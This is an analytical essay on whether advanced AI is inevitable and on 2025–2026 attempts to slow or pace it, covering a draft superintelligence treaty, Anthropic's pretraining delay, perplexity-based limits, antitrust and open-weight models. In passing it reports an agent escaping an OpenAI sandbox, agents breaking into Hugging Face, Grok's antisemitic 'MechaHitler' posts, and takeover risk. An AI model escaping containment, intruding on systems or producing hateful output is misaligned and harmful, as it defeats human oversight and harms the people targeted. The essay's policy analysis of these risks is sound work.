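Elon Musk has warned about AI for years while building it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. By June he was saying he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause he called for*).

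Musk's best-known expression of resignation dates from 9 July 2025, when his company xAI launched Grok 4. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good. He then said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the less likely, bad outcome, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

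Musk sounded more worried on The Katie Miller Podcast that December. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s ‘AI Nightmares’* (2025) quotes him as saying, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't." He asked listeners not to confuse his predictions with his wishes.

In October 2026 Musk seemed to welcome what he had feared, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. Torres is a critic of Musk, and a one-sentence post can be read in more than one way.

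Elon Musk cannot slow the whole industry, but he has great influence over his own company, xAI. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the kind of safety report that is standard in the industry, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The day before the launch, Grok had attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Competition may explain xAI's hurry, but its rivals did not prevent it from publishing a report.

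Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as a warning that superhuman AI could cause damage on the scale of civilisation. But in the essay Amodei also calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with them.

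But Amodei thinks only the arrival of powerful AI is inevitable, not the harm. He thinks people can overcome the risks if they act decisively, and calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully.

This plan weakens his claim about slowing down. If export controls can hold back a rival for several years, people do have one way to slow AI, and democracies could slow down too, giving up much of their lead without falling behind. His remark about doom also applies here, because governments that believe no agreement can work will not try to negotiate one.

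### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues admit that people have restrained some technologies. Grace offers a longer list, which is her guess at technologies with substantial economic value that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Four cases show how much the incentives matter.

Human cloning is the longest-lasting case of successful restraint. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and in the almost 30 years since, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries forbid it, although no binding worldwide treaty does. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country would have to wait decades for any advantage from cloning, so one generation of restraint shows little. They are right that the incentive is much weaker than for AI, which can earn money within months. Grace also mentions genetic modification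 of humans, which hardly any country pursues even though it might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But any competitive benefit from genetic modification would also take a generation to appear.

Restraint on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, lasted a much shorter time. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments for fear of creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with guidelines that required stricter precautions for riskier work and still ruled out some experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules in later years as the feared accidents did not happen, and by 1982 a company had approval to sell human insulin made in modified bacteria. Biologists were competing for discoveries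 and businesses soon hoped for profits, so the incentives were similar in kind to those for AI, but they were far smaller, and many of the laboratories depended on public grants. The technology was still developed, as a determinist would expect, but with precautions that people had chosen.

Biological weapons involve military rivalry, which makes them the closest of the four cases to an AI race between states. The United States renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty has banned them since 1975. The treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme that lasted into the early 1990s. Most countries appear to have complied, but they may have given up little. Grace wonders whether such weapons "just aren't useful". An epidemic can infect the side that starts it, and some states already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. An AI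 that nobody could control would also endanger its makers, but that risk would not discourage a government that expected to control its AI.

Nuclear power is the case with the most money at stake. The United States approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Both high costs and fear of accidents contributed. Other countries, including France and China, kept building reactors. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear energy was easy to give up because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar price. Drago answers that people can also create substitutes, as governments did when they subsidised wind and solar power long before either could compete with fossil fuels. He hopes that AI tools for workers could compete with full automation. Barnett and colleagues expect the tools to lose. Nobody can test either prediction yet, because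 no machines can do every job.

The Mechanize essay proposes nuclear weapons as the real test, because they give an overwhelming advantage and have no substitute. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. But only nine countries have them eight decades after the first bomb, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might by the 1970s. Grace considers this impressive coordination. Limiting who has a technology, even without preventing it, would also be valuable for many dangerous kinds of AI, but it would not be enough for a superintelligence that would kill everyone, because only one builder would need to succeed.

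Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts to control the printing press, British industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and strong encryption in the 1990s. Each time, the authorities were trying to stop the spread of something that already existed, and people can easily smuggle a drawing or copy a program. Training a leading AI model takes many specialised chips, which are harder to hide. Once trained, however, the model is a set of files that can spread much as encryption software did. These failures are therefore better evidence about controlling finished models than about preventing their creation.

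These cases refute the broad claim that people always develop whatever is possible and valuable. For example, Grace reports that the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people worldwide every year. The cases don't refute the narrower claim that people always develop technologies offering quick and overwhelming advantages, since none of the restrained technologies clearly offered one. But that claim applies to AI only if the AI benefits the people who build it. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy the world would be useless to its makers, so they might build it by mistake but would have no underlying economic incentive to do so.

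### Who gains from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan (2025) argues that the claim that superintelligence is inevitable benefits the people who make it. If a deadly machine is certain to come, the companies building it look like reluctant but necessary guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions made by very few people. He says the claim also draws public attention away from harms AI already causes, such as when software dictates warehouse workers' movements.

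Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs if they want to "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes the company's interest plain. Drago points out that skilled AI researchers are scarce, so the company needs them to believe that its goal is certain. He compares Barnett and colleagues to the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided whom to save but preached constantly to convert people. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone can believe an event is certain and still want to hasten it or profit from it. Drago also has an interest, since he co-founded a start-up and wants talented people to build AI that keeps humans in work.

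A commercial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. O'Sullivan's account also fits MIRI and Yampolskiy less well, because they warn about superintelligence but want nobody to build it. The narrative he criticizes supposedly keeps regulation to a minimum, yet he cites a 2023 US executive order that placed its most forceful duties on developers of the largest models. His criticism works better against talk of inevitability, which gives legislators a reason not to regulate AI, than against talk of danger, which encourages regulation.

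### From "it will happen" to "accept it"

*The inevitability fetish*, an essay by the blogger jodi7768, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should speed it up. Nobody can avoid death, for example, but people postpone it when they can, and very few think its certainty is a reason to bring it forward.

The second and third claims therefore need an argument that AI will be good. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller largely shares their determinism but complains that they give no evidence for these benefits, only a paragraph and a half of possibilities.

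If advanced AI would be as beneficial as its proponents claim, delaying it would do harm. If safe AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would mean about 60 million preventable deaths in a population of about 8 billion. Counting only people alive now, that delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 7.5. This calculation favours haste, because it assumes AI would end death overnight, which no technology would do, and it ignores future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that waiting would not reduce it, can still reasonably oppose a delay, but their argument then rests on weighing harms and benefits rather than on inevitability.

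Even if advanced AI is inevitable, its arrival date is not fixed. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. They also say that people can choose to hasten full automation. If effort can bring the date forward, withholding that effort can push it back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which Grace quotes, does not include a date. It is roughly that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops.

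Grace thinks people are wrong to dismiss a temporary delay as worthless. She grants that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, though regulation and public distaste have often slowed other technologies for longer. Each extra year gives researchers more time to work on safety and governments another chance to reach an agreement. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic.

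Who builds the technology, and with what safeguards, also remains open. Limits on nuclear weapons affected who built them, and the rules from Asilomar affected the safeguards. Someone certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2040 could still prefer a few closely inspected projects to fifty secret ones.

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable can also help bring it about. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings, which can ruin a sound bank. Similarly, a developer who is sure that its rivals will never stop has more reason to race them. Engineers who think somebody will build the system anyway have less reason to turn down the job, and legislators who think a law would be futile don't draft one. The prediction may still be correct for other reasons. But if all these people act on it and superintelligence then arrives, its arrival will not prove that it was unavoidable.

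## Attempts to slow or stop development in 2025 and 2026

Campaigners, companies and governments tried to slow or stop advanced AI between October 2025 and December 2026. Their attempts are a more direct test of the inevitability claim than the history of cloning or nuclear weapons, because they involve the technology, money and rivals that the claim is about.

Anyone who stops alone can delay the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has built, by no more than their lead, unless their rivals depend on their work. Suppose one company is two months ahead of the next. If it stops for six weeks, the most advanced AI arrives up to six weeks later. If it stops for a year, the second company catches up after two months, and the other ten months cause no further delay. Delaying the frontier by more than the lead would require the rivals to slow down too.

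### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports doing so and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from opposite sides of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

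People can sign the statement without taking a view on whether alignment is possible. The ban it calls for would end once scientists agree that someone has achieved alignment, so if alignment is impossible, the ban would be permanent, as Yampolskiy wants. The signatures show that many people want to stop development. But signing is easy, and the statement contains no thresholds, inspectors or penalties, so the signatures aren't yet evidence that development can be stopped.

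A month later, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt development toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Like the rest of MIRI, the researchers expect current alignment methods to fail but don't rule out that better ones could work, so the halt would last until development could proceed safely.

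The draft limits the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Developers could carry out runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The limit for further training of an existing model would be 10^23.

These limits are far below current practice, though perhaps by less than many people assume. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The treaty's ceiling is a hundredth of that figure. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it might miss some of the most capable ones.

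A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a run of 10^24 operations would match a present-day run of 10^26 in a little over four years. If it fell to a tenth each year, this would take two years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training and let the treaty's officials revise the thresholds.

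To verify the limits, inspectors would track chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. In training, an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need less than three days. Inspectors could therefore miss a few chips without much harm, but they would have to find any hidden data centre. This would be easier because large clusters use a lot of electricity and very few companies can make the chips.

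Research is much harder to police. Someone can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a handful of chips, so the draft relies on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers. These measures are probably the draft's weakest part, and the effect of a leak would grow as algorithms improved.

Members of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would answer violations with increasing pressure, up to destroying a facility as a last resort. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar demand in their book. A machine-written summary quoted in *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies* includes neutralising rogue data centres if necessary. Such a threat is hard to believe when the data centre belongs to a country with nuclear missiles. The treaty could bind the United States and China only as long as each preferred it to a race. Scher and colleagues think their text would be technically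 sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can postpone it until 2040 so that the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They ask governments for this delay even though they accept the weakest inevitability claim, that somebody will build superintelligence eventually.

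### Six weeks without pretraining

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter requesting less than a ban. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Pacing means controlling when AI above a given level of ability arrives.

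Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

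The AI Futures Project modelled the effect on safety and got a much smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

The main reason is that research continues while the run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can look for better training methods and test them on a small scale. The run that starts in January can use everything they find, so it should produce a better model than a run started in November. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls unused progress of this kind an "overhang". The paper discusses it as a drawback of a different restriction, but the same applies here, because a company that has kept improving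 its methods can catch up quickly once it resumes.

The company does lose the help the new AI model would have given its researchers during the delay. If they work 6% more slowly without it, they lose about 2.5 days of progress over 42 days. The 6% is an invented figure, chosen to match the model's result, but it illustrates how a long delay to one run can delay research only very briefly.

Anthropic made another commitment that may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have estimated what these and other measures would achieve:

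| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
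| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A waiting period causes more than a single delay because it applies to every new model, and each late model makes the next one later. The total effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing would gain an extra year or two, which his own proposals would not achieve.

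*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. For example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power this way would have to shift most of that to serving customers and safety research, and an independent auditor would check its accounts. Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year of slower development would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

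These estimates are not independent of one another, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the rest come from the AI Futures Project itself. If the model overstates how much each new AI speeds up research, its estimates will be wrong for every measure that withholds new AI from researchers. The group also campaigns for stronger measures than Anthropic's. Still, the explanation for the small effect doesn't depend on the details of the model.

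Anthropic also gains more than days of delay. If six weeks of security work prevents a theft, a rival that would have copied the model has to build its own.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the pause on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic's own data are compatible with this. 机器之心 reports that the company has three unreleased internal models, the latest from November, which scored well above its best public one. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Audited accounts of computing use, which Larsen and Dean propose, would be better evidence than either reader's guess.

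### What Amodei's plan assumes

Amodei's plan works only if alignment can be solved soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

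Lifland disagrees about the time required. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping, and thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. His group would pause research immediately, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China raced regardless, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. This strategy requires more cooperation from China than Amodei's does, but it has a fallback if China refuses.

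In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He earlier thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. He thinks the driver has to stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would then total at most 12 weeks.

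A reader of StanislavKrym's post used probabilities to explain Anthropic's reasons for not stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds quickly but only 60% when a rival does, then leaving the race makes the world less safe. This is a fair account of one company's position, but a joint slowdown might have better odds than either. Anthropic's answer is what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which good practices spread because rivals compete for the same recruits and customers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages everyone to go faster.

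### A limit on intelligence and how to measure it

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

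Altman and Brockman want shared limits on superintelligence even if alignment succeeds. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding" may be beyond people's control even when it is perfectly aligned. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. If alignment proved impossible, the limits would never loosen. The plan therefore does not depend on alignment being solvable, which is unusual for a proposal from a company building the technology. But it does need rivals to take part, and Altman and Brockman argue that without common rules, the careful companies will fall behind.

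Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a sandbox, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. But OpenAI still decides for itself when its safeguards are adequate, so it can declare them adequate at any time.

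They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Pretraining loss, the figure researchers usually publish, is the logarithm of perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released the company's scores a week earlier, writing that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of informing competitors. A METR employee quoted there thinks perplexity is a much better measure than the number of computing operations, because AI is now advancing largely by using those operations more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude supports this point.

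Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures and an offer to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it (Kaplan, 2026). Loss does not capture what models learn through reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which they learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Companies can change the score by adjusting how they train or test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

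Some of the figures reported by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) clearly show the first drawback. A lower loss is better, and the index combines several ability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their loss values. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, which is the same overhang problem.

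Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example of how a company could game a perplexity limit, by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, so it would appear hopeless at prediction. An auditor would catch this at once, but subtler tricks exist, and sometimes nobody could be certain whether a change to training was a trick or an improvement. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because companies could amend a weak standard later. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A limit based on these would be harder to game but also harder to agree on.

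### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies have to talk to each other to set common limits, but American antitrust law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to produce less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

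A lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to object to every meeting, even though it is only an allegation and publicly supporting a slowdown is very different from secretly agreeing to raise prices. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators instead. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but a promise not to train a model before a certain date looks much more like what the law forbids.

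A statute would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. American antitrust law also generally lets competitors lobby for rules that restrict them all. Amodei proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block a dangerous model before its release or even its training. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

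Unlike a voluntary promise, legislation would bind every competing American company, including those that think the danger is small, but it may come too late. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that if alignment is not solved during a rapid acceleration of AI research, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or very strong pacing within six to 12 months. He expects the companies or California to act faster than Congress, which he thinks might act only after an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now also calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

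### Governments that withdraw models and governments that talk

The US government has shown that it can make a leading developer stop selling a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" for early government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare describes both cases in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and argues that a licensing system now exists in practice.

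This is the clearest evidence that a government can restrain a company at the frontier. The government acted without a new treaty or statute, and without having to decide whether advanced AI can be aligned. But the withdrawal lasted 19 days, and taking a product off the market does not prevent its maker from training the next one. The government's action also did not restrain developers abroad. A secretive process is a poor basis for longer restraint too, because companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen and the public can't tell what standard a model has to meet.

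Talks between the United States and China have opened communication about AI but set no limits on its development. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but didn't describe any, and China's account was that AI should stay under human control.

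With a hotline, neither side has to slow down, admit inspectors or share a view of alignment, and both benefit if one can warn the other about an escaped agent. The United States and the Soviet Union also started small, setting up their hotline in 1963 and signing their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. Governments may not have nine years to move from a hotline to limits on AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially.

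### Three months behind, and free to download

Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by up to six to 12 months. The two figures measure different things, because Raschka compares only released models and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released.

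By Raschka's figure, if every closed developer in America froze its best public model, users could get an equally good one in about three months from a developer that had not agreed to stop. The June withdrawal worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can cut off access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, so any restriction has to come before release. A treaty or shared limit that left out open-weight developers would fail within months.

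If the leaders slowed down, followers could need more than three months to catch up. Lifland and colleagues argue that American pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil (train their own on the outputs of) and worse algorithms to steal. If half of a follower's progress came from copying and the leader stopped, the follower would need six months to close a three-month gap. This is the exception to the rule that an actor slowing down alone can gain no more time than its lead, and it gives the security work behind Anthropic's delay a second purpose. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from copying well enough to say how many months it adds.

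### Preparing society instead of slowing AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how soon it affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

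They therefore favour reforming institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Examples of resilience include hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack and software whose owners fix flaws before criminals find them. This approach does not require solving alignment, and it needs almost no cooperation from rivals, because a repaired server resists an attack whichever country built the attacking AI. It depends on fewer conditions than any other response in this period, and it addresses the open-weight problem better than withdrawal does.

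The three-month lag can even give defenders a useful head start. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, recalls that Anthropic found by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack as well as a national intelligence agency. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis. If defenders can repair the most important software before a comparable model is free to download, a short delay is enough for that purpose. Three months is very little time for a hospital or a water company, though, so a supporter of resilience has reason to want pacing as well.

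Resilience offers much less protection against the danger that worries MIRI, because a system able to defeat every human defence would defeat the improved ones too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. The early evidence for such automation is strong. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one.

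Kapoor and his colleagues expect the delays to come later, when organisations try to put AI to use, so faster research would not by itself refute them. Their argument is persuasive about the economy, where a bank may take years to change how it approves loans. It is weaker for harms that don't depend on institutions adopting AI, as when agents broke into Hugging Face.
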